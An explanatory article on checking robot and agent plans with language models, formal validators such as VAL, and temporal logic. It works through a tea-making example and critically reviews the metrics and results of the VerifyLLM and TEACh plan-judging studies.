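# Using Large Language Models for Common-Sense Verification of Plans

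## Plans, unstated requirements and ways of checking them

Common-sense verification means checking a plan, before anyone carries it out, against both the written rules and the requirements people take for granted. The plan may be for a household robot or a software agent, a program that acts on its own, such as by editing files or placing orders.

The older way to check a plan is formal verification. An algorithm compares the plan with an explicit model of the world and an explicit requirement, and the verdict follows from the model with certainty. The newer way is a language-model check. Someone describes the plan to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and asks whether the plan or one of its steps is sound. The model gives an answer without a proof. This check is attractive because these models have learned from enormous amounts of ordinary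 text, a good deal of it about kitchens, tools and doors, so they may detect a problem that no rule mentions. They may also miss a plain violation or reject a good plan.

### A plan for making tea

Suppose a robot has to make a cup of tea. A *plan* is an ordered sequence of actions meant to reach a goal from a given starting state: here, fill the kettle, boil it, put a tea bag in the cup, pour. A *state* is a list of what is true at one moment. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before the robot can do it, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. The *goal* is a condition on the last state, in this case that there is tea in the cup. A written model of the kitchen could be as small as this:

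| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill kettle | kettle empty | kettle full | kettle empty |
| Boil kettle | kettle full | water hot | nothing |
| Put bag in cup | cup empty | bag in cup | cup empty |
| Pour | kettle full, water hot, bag in cup | tea in cup, kettle empty | kettle full, water hot |

Planning researchers usually write such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A PDDL description consists of a domain (the available facts and actions), an initial state, and a goal (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*). In the tea example, the initial state is "kettle empty, cup empty".

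*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines a planning task as a set of states S, a set of actions A, an initial state s₀, a set of goal states G, and a function γ. If action a is applicable in state s, meaning that its preconditions hold there, γ(s, a) is the next state. Otherwise, γ(s, a) is undefined. A plan a₁, …, a_T is *executable* if, starting from s₀, each action is applicable in the state the previous actions produce. It is *valid* if it is executable and the last state s_T belongs to G.

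Checking validity therefore only requires keeping track of which facts are true as the plan proceeds, and the best-known program for this is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox, who describe it in *VAL* (2004), first built it for a planning competition whose entrants produced several thousand plans. VAL goes through the actions in order and checks that each action's preconditions hold in the current state. If they do, it removes the facts the action makes false, adds the facts the action makes true, and moves to the next action. After the last action, it checks whether the final state satisfies the goal.

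| Step | Do the preconditions hold? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | kettle empty, cup empty |
| Fill kettle | yes | kettle full, cup empty |
| Boil kettle | yes | kettle full, water hot, cup empty |
| Put bag in cup | yes | kettle full, water hot, bag in cup |
| Pour | yes | kettle empty, bag in cup, tea in cup |

"Tea in cup" is in the last row, so the plan is valid. If boiling came before filling, the plan would fail at its first step, because "kettle full" is not in the initial state. VAL can also give repair advice, which here would amount to "make 'kettle full' true at this point". Finding an action that does this is a separate problem, which in the worst case is as hard as planning from scratch.

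The first failure in a plan deserves the most attention. Kumar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* that an inapplicable action leaves the next state undefined, so later apparent errors may only be consequences of it.

Howey and colleagues extended VAL to apply the same bookkeeping to actions that take time and quantities that change continuously, and used it in planning operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander. VAL traced the battery's charge as a curve, which rose with power from the solar panels and fell as equipment drew on it, and flagged the periods when the charge dropped below a critical level. Checking only the start and end of an activity can miss such a drop.

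A *sound validator* is a program that never accepts a plan that is invalid under its written model. VAL is the standard example, though its soundness depends on its code. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) warned that VAL's many speed optimisations sometimes make it hard to see how the program relates to the official meaning of PDDL, so the two might not quite agree. Checking a language model's plan also requires translating loosely worded steps into the named actions of the written model. When a step matches no known action, the verifier in *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark of planning tasks with constraints on when things happen, replaces it with the action whose name has the closest spelling. If that guess is wrong, the validator returns a correct verdict on a different plan from the one the language model proposed.

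### A flaw outside the written model

In a variant of this example, the cup is upside down but everything else is the same. The kettle is where it was, the robot has the same four actions, and the cup is still empty. In *VerifyLLM*, Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025) motivate their work on household robots with nearly the same case, a robot that tries to pour water into an upside-down glass.

VAL accepts the plan because the model has no fact about which way up the cup is. The trace is the same as before, and "tea in cup" holds in the final state. In the kitchen, however, the cup is upside down, so the bag sits on its base and the water spills over the counter. VAL has worked correctly, since it checks only validity and the plan is valid. But the plan is not *commonsense-consistent*, because a commonsense-consistent plan also respects the requirements that nobody wrote down because people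 take them for granted.

The obvious fix is to write the requirement down. If we add the fact "cup upright" and make it a precondition of putting the bag in and of pouring, VAL will reject the plan at its third step. That works for this cup, but the next one may be cracked, have a lid on, or have washing-up liquid in the bottom. The tea bag may still be in its wrapper, or the kettle may be unplugged. A precondition ruling out each of these is as easy to add as "cup upright", but somebody has to think of it first.

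John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named this difficulty the *qualification problem*. His 1980 paper *Circumscription* uses the example of a rule that one can cross a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can add conditions until the rule is far too cumbersome to use, and the next reader will still think of one that is missing. McCarthy makes the same point with an old puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. An "inventive dunce" who is told the solution objects that the boat might leak, which no sentence in the puzzle excludes. If leaks are ruled out, the dunce brings up a sea monster, which the puzzle doesn't exclude either.

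Even a large team could not complete the list of unstated requirements. The requirements depend on everything that could be the case in the world, and the list covers only what its writers thought of, so there is always room for another exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes the exceptions to just about any common-sense generalisation as open-ended and seemingly unmanageable. McCarthy's later example of such a generalisation was that turning the ignition key starts the car.

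McCarthy's own answer was to stop listing conditions and reason by default. A boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and a program may assume that the only things preventing it are those that follow from the facts it has. He called this rule circumscription. Unlike in ordinary logical deduction, adding a fact can remove a conclusion, so adding "the boat has a leak" can stop the program from concluding that the boat can cross. The rule resembles everyday human reasoning, and it lets a designer add exceptions gradually without rewriting what is already there.

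Default reasoning alone does not prevent the tea plan from failing. A program reasoning this way assumes that the cup is usable until its facts imply otherwise. To detect the problem, it needs both the observation that this cup is upside down and the general knowledge that an upside-down cup holds no water. McCarthy made clear that the conclusion is correct only if one has taken all the relevant facts into account. The program doesn't have to rule out every possible problem before proceeding, but somebody still has to supply the knowledge of what could go wrong. The encyclopedia entry describes the consequence for planning: "Acceptance of a plan, unlike acceptance of a proof, is risky."

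One criticism in the same entry is that standard formalisms do not separate actions that nobody can attempt, such as boarding a plane in London while in Sydney, from actions that one can attempt but that will go wrong, such as withdrawing more money than an account holds. Pouring over an upturned cup is the second kind of action. The robot's arm moves as planned, so a monitor that checks only for actions the robot cannot perform would not detect the problem.

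### The frame problem

Writers often mention the qualification problem together with the *frame problem*, and the two are easy to confuse. The qualification problem concerns what must be true for an action to work, while the frame problem concerns what the action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the latter with a red object in a house that is painted blue and then moved to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden. The rules for painting and moving logically imply only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. One can add a rule for each such non-effect, but with M actions and N properties that takes almost M × N rules. Even the tea model, with four actions and six facts, would need fifteen such rules, because only nine of its 24 pairs of action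 and fact are effects.

VAL needs none of them, since any fact that an action does not strike out simply stays in the state. That convention is a crude form of what logicians call the common-sense law of inertia, and for the narrow technical purpose it does the job. The encyclopedia counts the frame problem in this sense as more or less solved. (Philosophers have made a wider problem of it, about how a mind ever works out which of its beliefs an action bears on, and that one remains in dispute.)

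The convention risks missing indirect effects. If a robot moves a cup with a spoon in it, the spoon moves too, but a model that lists only the cup's new position still records the spoon as on the shelf. Specialists call this the ramification problem. A written model used to check plans can therefore omit effects as well as preconditions.

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much ordinary test problems leave out. It added constraints in plain English, each one sentence long, to widely used planning benchmarks. The added sentence consistently halved performance across four reasoning models and four datasets. The models were given these constraints, but in the upturned cup example a checker also has to come up with the constraint, which is the part people hope language models can do.

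### Valid, sensible, efficient, safe

Asking whether a plan is good combines at least four questions, and people often cite a study of one as if it were a study of another.

The upturned cup example showed that validity and commonsense consistency are different properties, and efficiency is a third. VAL accepts a plan that fills the kettle, boils it twice, adds the bag and pours, because boiling requires only a full kettle. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues score efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest valid plan by the length of the plan being scored, so this five-step plan gets 4/5, or 0.8. The verifier in LexiCon likewise sorts plans into invalid, valid but suboptimal, and optimal. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, instead count a redundant step as an error, so a language model that flagged the second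 boiling would earn credit in their study for rejecting a plan that a validator rightly accepts.

A plan is safe if it neither causes harm while it is carried out nor leaves any behind. Suppose the kettle sits on a gas hob and the plan never turns the gas off. The plan makes the tea, meets every written precondition and wastes no steps, but it leaves an empty kettle on a lit flame. Safety partly overlaps with common sense. Most people take it for granted that one turns off the gas, but a robot that pours cold water over a tea bag defies common sense without harming anyone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a property to state and check separately. It recommends measuring a "safe success rate", the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and without breaking the safety requirement, so an agent that stays safe by doing nothing scores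 zero.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "valid". Kumar and Cohen call a plan valid if it breaks no rule, and successful if it also reaches the goal. They gave the language model DeepSeek V3 the full layout of a small grid with two rooms and asked it for routes. With the best of their comparison methods, which samples five answers and takes the majority, 59% of routes stayed on the grid and out of the walls, 45% also reached the goal, and 43% did so in the fewest possible steps. A reader who took "valid" in its usual sense, which includes reaching the goal, would mistake the 59% for the share of routes that got there. From here on, a plan is valid only if each action's written preconditions hold when the action is taken and the final state meets the written goal.

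The reverse mistake is to check only the final state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that a success rate based on the final state will count a run as a success even if it reached its goal after an illegal step. They therefore end a run at the first inapplicable action, reasoning that such an action would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible in a deployed system.

### Requirements about order in time

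A precondition concerns a single moment. Many requirements concern the whole course of a plan, and for these researchers often use *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, a formal language for statements about order in time. It takes the simple facts of a model, joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds a few operators. Three of them do most of the work:

- **F p**, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later point. F(tea in cup) requires that tea gets made at some stage.
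- **G p**, "always p": p is true now and at every later point. G(not (gas lit and kettle empty)) forbids heating an empty kettle at any time.
- **p U q**, "p until q": q becomes true at some point, and p holds at every point before that. (kettle on hob) U (water hot) requires the kettle to stay put until the water has heated.

Standard LTL describes runs that never end, such as an operating system might have. A plan does end, so Dantas and colleagues use a version of LTL for finite sequences, in which "always" means "up to the last state".

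A plain-English gloss of a formula can hide details that affect which plans pass. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) write the goal of a plan as F(goal), "the goal holds at some point", and give it to a model checker, a program that searches a formal model for a run that breaks the formula. This formula alone is weaker than validity. A plan that brews tea and then tips it down the sink satisfies F(tea in cup), but it is invalid because there is no tea in the cup at the end. The stricter F(G(tea in cup)), "from some point on there is always tea in the cup", rules out such plans.

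LTL does not address the qualification problem, because a formula can refer only to facts that somebody has put into the model. For example, a one-line formula can forbid pouring while the cup is not upright, but only if the model includes a fact for whether the cup is upright.

### Counting a check's mistakes

A check can make two kinds of error. It can pass a flawed plan or step, which is a *false acceptance*, or flag a good one as flawed, which is a *false rejection*. The two are seldom equally harmful. A false acceptance may result in boiling water on the counter, while a false rejection usually wastes time or makes a planner change something that was fine.

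Most studies report the two errors indirectly, as *precision* and *recall*. Both depend on which cases count as "positive". Precision is the share of cases the check labelled positive that really were positive. Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the check labelled positive. Many papers add F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Studies of plan checking disagree about what "positive" means. Hariharan and colleagues state that their positives are erroneous actions, so recall is the share of errors the check caught, and a false negative is an error it missed. Ramani and colleagues count valid plans as positive, so by low recall they mean that good plans were rejected. Stechly and colleagues also use "false negative" this way, for a correct solution that the language model rejected.

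The choice changes the numbers a good deal. Imagine a check that goes through 100 steps, of which 20 are flawed. It flags 18 steps, 15 of them flawed and 3 sound. That makes 5 false acceptances and 3 false rejections, however one labels things. The reported scores are another matter:

| | Flawed step counts as positive | Sound step counts as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 15 of 18 = 83% | 77 of 82 = 94% |
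| Recall | 15 of 20 = 75% | 77 of 80 = 96% |
| F1 | 79% | 95% |

The check passes one flawed step in four, yet its precision is 94% when sound steps are counted as positives. Most steps in most plans are sound, so this convention will tend to make a check look better than it is. The precision figure doesn't show how often the check passes flawed steps, which is the error a robot's owner would care about.

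The studies also count different things. Hariharan and colleagues score single actions, while Ramani and colleagues score whole plans, where one bad step in ten makes the entire plan invalid. Some checks can end without a verdict, for instance when a translation into a formal language fails to parse. Ramani and colleagues leave these cases out of their scores and report them separately. Counting them as rejections would lower the accuracy, and counting them as acceptances could make the method look more reliable than it is.

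## Household robot plans checked with a temporal formula and a language model

A request for tea doesn't mention filling the kettle, so a household robot that plans from the request may leave that step out. *Common Sense Plan Verification with Large Language Models* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025), presented at a conference in October 2024, describes a method meant to fill such gaps before the robot moves. The method first turns the instruction into a formula of linear temporal logic. It then asks a language model whether the robot can get from one state to the next, and uses the answers to complete the plan. For example, a model with ordinary knowledge of kettles should answer that "kettle empty" can't lead straight to "water hot", which means that a step is missing. The researchers demonstrated the method on one collection of cooking tasks and one of household chores.

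With this method, nobody has to write down that a kettle needs water. But the model's answers depend on how much the state descriptions include. If neither description includes the fact that the glass is upside down, the model has no basis for rejecting the pouring step.

### How VerifyLLM works

VerifyLLM, which the same three researchers published in July 2025, keeps the formula but has the language model look at several steps together. Mitrevski, Ramirez-Amaro and Dean (2026), in *From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs*, distinguish it from systems that use such a formula to produce a plan, because VerifyLLM takes a finished plan and looks for problems in it. The procedure has four stages:

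1. A language model translates the task into an LTL formula, guided by a few worked examples in its prompt.
2. The system checks the formula's syntax, that is, whether it is well formed.
3. A language model reads the plan through a sliding window, a short run of consecutive actions that moves along the plan. The formula serves as guidance.
4. The model decides whether to keep a step, move it, remove it or add a new one.

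The last three decisions match the three kinds of flaw Grigorev and colleagues looked for: position errors, redundant actions and missing prerequisites.

The researchers' example formula for making tea is F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve), where ∧ means "and". Suppose a planner proposes "heat water, heat water, serve, add tea". The formula is well formed, so it passes the syntax check, and all four actions fit into one window of five. A good checker would remove the second heating, move serving to the end and add "fill kettle" at the start, giving "fill kettle, heat water, add tea, serve".

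None of these three corrections follows from the formula; they all came from the language model's own knowledge of tea. Each F only requires that its action happen at some point, and all three actions happen in the original plan. The formula is therefore true of the flawed plan, and would be true even if serving came first.

### Writing the order into the formula

Temporal logic can express order. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), a catalogue of 22 common requirements for robots with a formula for each, uses separate F terms for visiting places "in an unspecified order" and nested F terms for visiting them in sequence. With nesting, the tea formula would become F(heat_water ∧ F(add_tea ∧ F(serve))), which means that the robot eventually heats water, from then on eventually adds tea, and from then on eventually serves.

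A robot that serves an empty cup first and then completes the whole sequence correctly also satisfies the nested formula. The catalogue prevents this with "until" clauses, which forbid a later step until an earlier one has happened. But a formula can also impose more order than the task needs. The tea can go into the cup before or after the water heats, and only serving has to wait for both. The last column below uses a formula that requires only this order: F(serve) ∧ (¬serve U heat_water) ∧ (¬serve U add_tea), where ¬ means "not".

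| Plan | Separate F terms | Nested F terms | Serving waits for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| heat, add, serve | true | true | true |
| add, heat, serve | true | false | true |
| serve, heat, add | true | false | false |
| serve, heat, add, serve | true | true | false |

The separate terms accept both bad plans. The nested terms accept one of them and reject a good way of making tea. The translator must already know which steps depend on which to choose the right formula, and that knowledge is much of the common sense the check was supposed to supply. A syntax check can't identify the right formula, because all three are well formed. Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write well-formed LTL more than 90% of the time but often fail to capture the intended property.

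A better formula would also have a limited effect on VerifyLLM, because the language model produces the verdict. The method is a language-model check with a formula in the prompt, although Dantas and colleagues describe it as LTL verification. A system by Wu and others, which Mitrevski and colleagues also describe, is closer to formal verification. It compiles the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks which requirements a run has met so far, and uses the automaton to enforce the constraints while a language model writes the plan.

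### Results on 71 instructions

The researchers tested VerifyLLM on 71 household instructions from *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022). Small language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters wrote the plans, and VerifyLLM edited them. The researchers then compared the edited plans with reference plans that people had written for VirtualHome, a simulated home.

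They compared the edited plan with the reference plan on four measures. Similarity depends on the longest common subsequence, the longest list of steps that both plans contain in the same order, with or without other steps in between. Its length is normally divided by the length of the longer plan, so identical plans score 1. Missing actions are those in the reference but not in the edited plan, and extra actions are the reverse. They found order errors by comparing the two plans position by position.

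| Check | Similarity | Missing | Extra | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plan by Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters) | 0.0717 | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| Llama, looking at neighbouring pairs of steps | 0.0656 | 10.38 | 11.40 | 19.04 |
| Llama, reasoning step by step | 0.0705 | 10.38 | 9.35 | 16.80 |
| Llama, reasoning over a window | 0.0623 | 10.38 | 13.47 | 22.84 |
| VerifyLLM with Llama | 0.0982 | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
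| VerifyLLM with Claude | 0.183 | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |

With Claude as the checker, similarity rose to two and a half times its starting value and order errors fell by 43%. Missing actions fell by only 0.11 per plan, a net gain of one reference step for every nine plans. This is the most disappointing result in the table, because the steps that planners leave out, such as preparations and safety checks, are the ones people take for granted. With the small Llama model, missing actions rose by nearly one per plan, meaning the check removed more reference steps than it added.

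Most of the improvement came with the switch from the small Llama model to Claude. All three rival methods ran on the small Llama, and on that model VerifyLLM improved similarity only to 0.0982 and order errors to 15.12. Claude is far more capable than the model that wrote the plans, and none of the reported runs had Claude write a plan from scratch. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from checking the plans and how much came from having a better model rewrite them.

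### What happened without the formula

The researchers also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to find out what it contributes.

| Version | Similarity | Missing | Extra | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system with Claude | 0.183 | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |
| Without the LTL formula | 0.178 | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |
| Without the language-model check | 0.0717 | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |

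Without the formula, similarity fell by 0.005 and there were slightly fewer extra actions. About 95% of the improvement in similarity and in order errors remained. With 71 instructions, differences this small may well be noise.

The last row is identical to the row for unverified plans in the earlier table. With the language-model check switched off, the formula changed nothing, as one would expect if no algorithm tests the plan against it. The researchers concluded that both components are critical, though they granted that the formula's effect was "relatively limited". Their results support that conclusion only for the language model. The results don't show that temporal logic is useless for checking plans, because VerifyLLM used it only as a hint, and a formula like the one for tea is a weak hint.

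### Counting order errors

The order-error measure has a flaw that affects how to read the fall from 16.48 to 9.47. It counts the positions at which the two plans differ, up to the end of the shorter one, and then adds one error for each step by which the generated plan is longer than the reference. A single extra step at the start therefore shifts everything after it out of place. Here are five plans scored against the reference "fill kettle, boil kettle, put bag in cup, pour":

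| Plan | Makes tea? | Similarity | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| fill, boil, bag, pour | yes | 1.00 | 0 |
| walk to kitchen, fill, boil, bag, pour | yes | 0.80 | 5 |
| bag, fill, boil, pour | yes | 0.75 | 3 |
| pour, bag, boil, fill | no | 0.25 | 4 |
| fill | no | 0.25 | 0 |

The second plan has all four steps in the right order but gets five order errors, while the fourth has them exactly backwards and gets four. A plan that only fills the kettle gets none. Similarity does better because it at least ranks the three working plans above the two useless ones.

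The odd results arise because the number of "order errors" always equals the length of the generated plan minus the number of positions at which it exactly matches the reference. Let the reference have n steps and the generated plan m, and let k be the number of matching positions. If the generated plan is at least as long as the reference, the formula gives (n − k) + (m − n) = m − k. If it is shorter, the formula gives m − k directly.

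If the researchers computed the measure as they defined it, the unverified plans averaged at least 16.48 steps but contained far fewer different actions. The VirtualHome reference plans average 11.6 steps (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018, *VirtualHome*). If the 71 references were typical, a plan that missed 10.28 of its reference's actions shared only one or two with it. With the 9.14 extra actions, the plan had ten or eleven different actions in sixteen or seventeen steps, so around six steps were repetitions. By the same arithmetic, the plans had few or no repetitions after Claude's edits.

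The plans share so little with their references that better ordering can explain only a small part of the fall in order errors. Most of the fall must come from shorter plans, most likely because Claude deleted repeated steps. That is an improvement, since redundant actions were one of the three flaws the researchers were looking for, but they are also the easiest of the three to find. A few lines of ordinary code could delete a step that merely repeats the one before it.

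Shortening a plan can also raise its similarity score, because the formula divides by the length of the longer plan. Cutting a plan from 17 steps to the length of its reference would raise a score of 0.0717 to about 0.10 without adding any correct steps. The rest of the rise to 0.183 reflects a closer match to the reference.

### Likeness to one person's plan

A closer likeness is worth having only if the reference is a good standard, and here the origin of the reference plans matters. Puig and colleagues asked online workers to describe household activities, then asked workers to turn the descriptions into programs, sequences of simple commands such as "walk to sofa" and "sit on sofa". Many people wrote programs for the same activity, and their programs were often very different:

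| Activity | Programs | Average similarity between two people's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Watch TV | 128 | 0.40 |
| Make coffee | 69 | 0.26 |
| Fold laundry | 11 | 0.08 |
| Clean | 42 | 0.04 |

The unverified Llama plans resembled their references about as little as two people's plans for folding laundry resemble each other, so a score of 0.0717 can describe either a bad plan or a good plan that differs from the reference. Huang and colleagues found that the highest similarity between two human plans for the same task was only 0.489. They warned that most tasks have a single human plan, although there are many plausible ways to do them. They used similarity as a stand-in for human judgement, which is too costly to collect at scale.

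Their own results show how badly the stand-in can fail. Plans in free text by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a similarity of 17.82%, almost the same as VerifyLLM's best score. Human judges nevertheless considered 77.86% of them correct, more than the 70.05% they gave to the human-written plans. After further training on VirtualHome examples, a smaller version of GPT-3 reached a similarity of 34.08%, nearly twice as high, but the judges rated only 64.92% of its plans correct. (The human plans were at a disadvantage, because their writers had to work with a fixed set of commands.)

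Human ratings are also an imperfect standard for common sense. Huang and colleagues noticed that small models sometimes gave the single step "go to bed" as a plan for "go to sleep", and that judges sometimes accepted such plans, perhaps because they filled in the obvious missing steps themselves.

The people who wrote the reference plans made the same kind of omission. When Puig and colleagues had workers rate 100 of the programs, the workers judged 64% complete, while 28% lacked minor steps and 8% lacked crucial ones, such as filling a glass before drinking from it. If the reference plan omits filling the glass, a checker's adding that step counts as an extra action and lowers the similarity score, even though common-sense verification is meant to make this correction.

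The reference plans also can't test the upside-down glass case that motivated the work. The workers wrote from imagination, and their plans contain no upside-down glasses, so a plan that turns the glass over first would lose points.

Some researchers have moved to more flexible references. *EMMOE* (2025), a benchmark for robots that move around a home and handle objects, gives each task several "keypaths" for the different ways of completing it. *Robobench* (2025) records which steps must come before which and accepts any order that respects this, so the tea bag could go in before or after the kettle boils. Its drawback is that one model's score depends on another's common sense, because a multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, simulates the plan and decides whether each step's preconditions hold.

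*HELP* (2025), a planner for household tasks, still scores plans against a single reference plan, using exact matches and common subsequences. It does so partly because success in a simulator also depends on the simulated physics and the control of the robot. That is a fair reason to score plans without running them, but it doesn't require using a single reference plan when several different plans would complete the task.

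### Finding a flaw and repairing it

All the scores so far measure the edited plan, not how many flaws the checker found or missed, or how often it damaged a sound step. A worked example on the project page of Grigorev and colleagues shows why this matters. The task is to give milk to a cat, and the original plan is to walk to the home office, to the bedroom twice, and back to the home office. VerifyLLM correctly flagged the repeated walk, the missing steps for milk, bowl and feeding, and the illogical order. In its improved plan, the robot visits the bedroom and then the home office, picks up the milk, carries it to the kitchen, pours it into a bowl and sets the bowl down for the cat.

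The final plan is much better than the first and might get the cat its milk. But its first two walks have no obvious purpose, the robot picks up the milk before it reaches the kitchen, and it never fetches a bowl. The check identified the first plan as bad, which was easy, but then returned a plan with a missing prerequisite and at least one step in a doubtful position, two of the flaws it is meant to find. If the final plan counts as checked, it is a false acceptance.

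One experiment did report F1 scores for different window sizes. F1 was 0.58 with three actions in view, 0.65 with five and 0.54 with seven. The researchers reasoned that three actions give too little context and that seven add irrelevant detail. They chose five, which is less than half the length of an average VirtualHome program. If a plan lights the gas at its second step and should turn it off at its tenth, no window of five contains both steps. The formula could apply that requirement to the whole plan, but only if the translation included it.

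An F1 of 0.65 is modest, and it doesn't show the balance between false positives and false negatives. Precision and recall of 65% each would produce that score, as would 90% precision and 51% recall. If flawed steps are the positives, the checker misses about a third of them in the first case and about half in the second. That is a large difference for a robot that handles boiling water, and measuring it requires plans in which people have marked each incorrect step.

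## Recorded tasks judged step by step

Hariharan and colleagues took 100 episodes from TEACh, a dataset of household tasks that people carried out by steering a robot through a simulated home. The episodes cover 15 kinds of task, such as making coffee or setting a dinner table, and contain 1,408 actions, about 14 per episode. The researchers marked by hand which actions were unnecessary or wrong and where a step was missing, so that they could count how many of these flaws a language model found.

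The recordings contain many flaws. People picked up things they didn't need and switched off appliances they had never switched on. A robot that learns by imitating these recordings may copy the unnecessary actions, so the researchers wanted to clean the data. People had already carried out these plans, but the language model saw only a goal and a list of actions, with no images or access to the simulator. A check before a robot moves would often have to rely on the same kind of information.

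### A judge and a planner

The method uses two roles, which one language model or two different ones can fill:

1. The system turns the recording into a list of short commands, such as one for picking up a potato, each with a comment in plain English.
2. The *judge* reads the goal and the whole list. For each action it explains what the action does and whether the goal needs it. It can mark an action for removal, with a reason, or describe a step that is missing.
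3. The *planner* rewrites the list to follow the judge's comments.
4. The judge reads the new version. The loop ends when the judge has no more objections, or after five rounds.

The judge is prompted to look for redundant or unnecessary actions and missing ones. Contradictory actions, which work against an earlier step or the goal, count as actions to remove. The prompt contains no rules about kitchens and, unlike VerifyLLM's, no temporal formula.

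One of the prompts has a language model infer the goal from the actions and their context, which is a possible weak point. If somebody who meant to make a sandwich slices the bread and then stops, the model may infer that the goal was only to slice bread and not flag the missing steps as an error.

### Results from a single reading

In the first experiment, each judge read the original recordings once. Recall is again the share of flaws that the judge found, and the last two columns are calculated from recall and precision.

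| Judge | Recall | Precision | False acceptances per 100 flaws | False rejections per 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 80% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 32 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 74% | 90% | 26 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 74% | 85% | 26 | 13 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 22% | 71% | 78 | 9 |

All four language models did far better than the fixed rules, but this doesn't show that they would beat formal verification. A validator with a written model of the kitchen would detect every attempt to switch off an appliance that isn't on. But it would miss a pointless trip to fetch a potato, which the language models often flagged.

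DeepSeek-R1 was the most lenient judge. Every step it flagged was flawed, but it missed about a third of the flaws. The stricter o4-mini found more of them but wrongly flagged a few good steps. A lenient judge is useful for cleaning recordings because it won't delete a step the task needs. The stricter judge is usually safer for checking a plan before a robot acts. The other two models had lower precision and recall than o4-mini, so there was no similar reason to choose either of them.

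All four came out in the first half of 2025, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current models.

### Results after several rounds

The researchers then ran the full loop, pairing each judge with each of the four models as planner. The ranges below cover each judge's four pairings.

| Judge | Recall, one reading | Recall, full loop | Precision, one reading | Precision, full loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
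| o4-mini | 80% | 85–90% | 93% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 62–68% | 100% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 84–89% | 90% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 75–81% | 85% | 89–93% |

Hariharan and colleagues conclude that the loop raises recall by 5–10% without a loss of precision. The average gain over all sixteen pairings is 5.5 points, but the judges differ too much for this average to be very useful. Gemini 2.5 improved on both measures and did best with itself as planner, at 89% recall and 99% precision. Its recall was 21 points higher than DeepSeek-R1's best, at almost the same precision, so a judge can find many more flaws without raising many false alarms. With o4-mini, recall rose and precision fell, whichever model did the rewriting, while DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing on either measure.

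The paper's summary reports "up to 90% recall and 100% precision", but no single judge achieved both. The 90% recall came from o4-mini, in a pairing where its precision was 80%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision but never found more than 68% of the flaws.

DeepSeek-R1's recall of 62% in one pairing is odd, because if objections accumulate across rounds, more rounds can't lower recall below the first reading's 68%. Either the judge's answers vary from run to run, or the two experiments measured slightly different things. Either way, a gap of a few points between pairings means little.

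### Which flaws the judges found

The judges were good at catching flaws visible in a few words of the list. They flagged cases where someone switched off a microwave before turning it on, picked up a remote control in the middle of cooking, or sliced the bread but never put the sandwich together. Hariharan and colleagues' conference slides show a note telling the planner to remove the step of picking up a potato from a plan to make coffee.

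The models tended to miss cases where someone picked up an object long before using it. Each step looks sensible by itself because the task does need the object. The flaw only appears when one compares the pick-up with the much later use and considers what the person was doing in between. This flaw wastes effort without necessarily spoiling the result, but the same oversight would be worse with a gas ring that someone lights at the start and doesn't need until the end.

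The judges also flagged some good steps, sometimes because they mistook preparation that spans several steps for redundancy. In another example, the goal is to set a dinner table, and the recorded steps are "pick up plate, place it on the dining table, pick up plate." The judge wanted to remove the second pick-up. Hariharan and colleagues classify this as reuse of objects, although the person was fetching a second plate. Both plates are labeled "Plate" in the text, so the person seems to be taking the first one away again. If the planner follows the advice, the table will be one plate short. An image of the scene, or a different name for each plate, would probably have prevented the mistake.

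These examples concern relevance, order and completeness. None involves an unstated physical requirement like the upright cup. The recall figures pool all of these flaws, so a judge that missed 20% of them would get the same score whether it overlooked harmless detours or missing steps that ruin the meal.

The researchers also state that the method keeps the parts of a recording where people recover from their own mistakes, which would be useful for training robots to do the same. This seems hard to reconcile with their definition of a redundant action, which includes operations that cancel each other out. Someone who takes the wrong cup from a shelf and puts it back is recovering from a mistake, but the two actions also cancel each other out.

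### When the judge stops objecting

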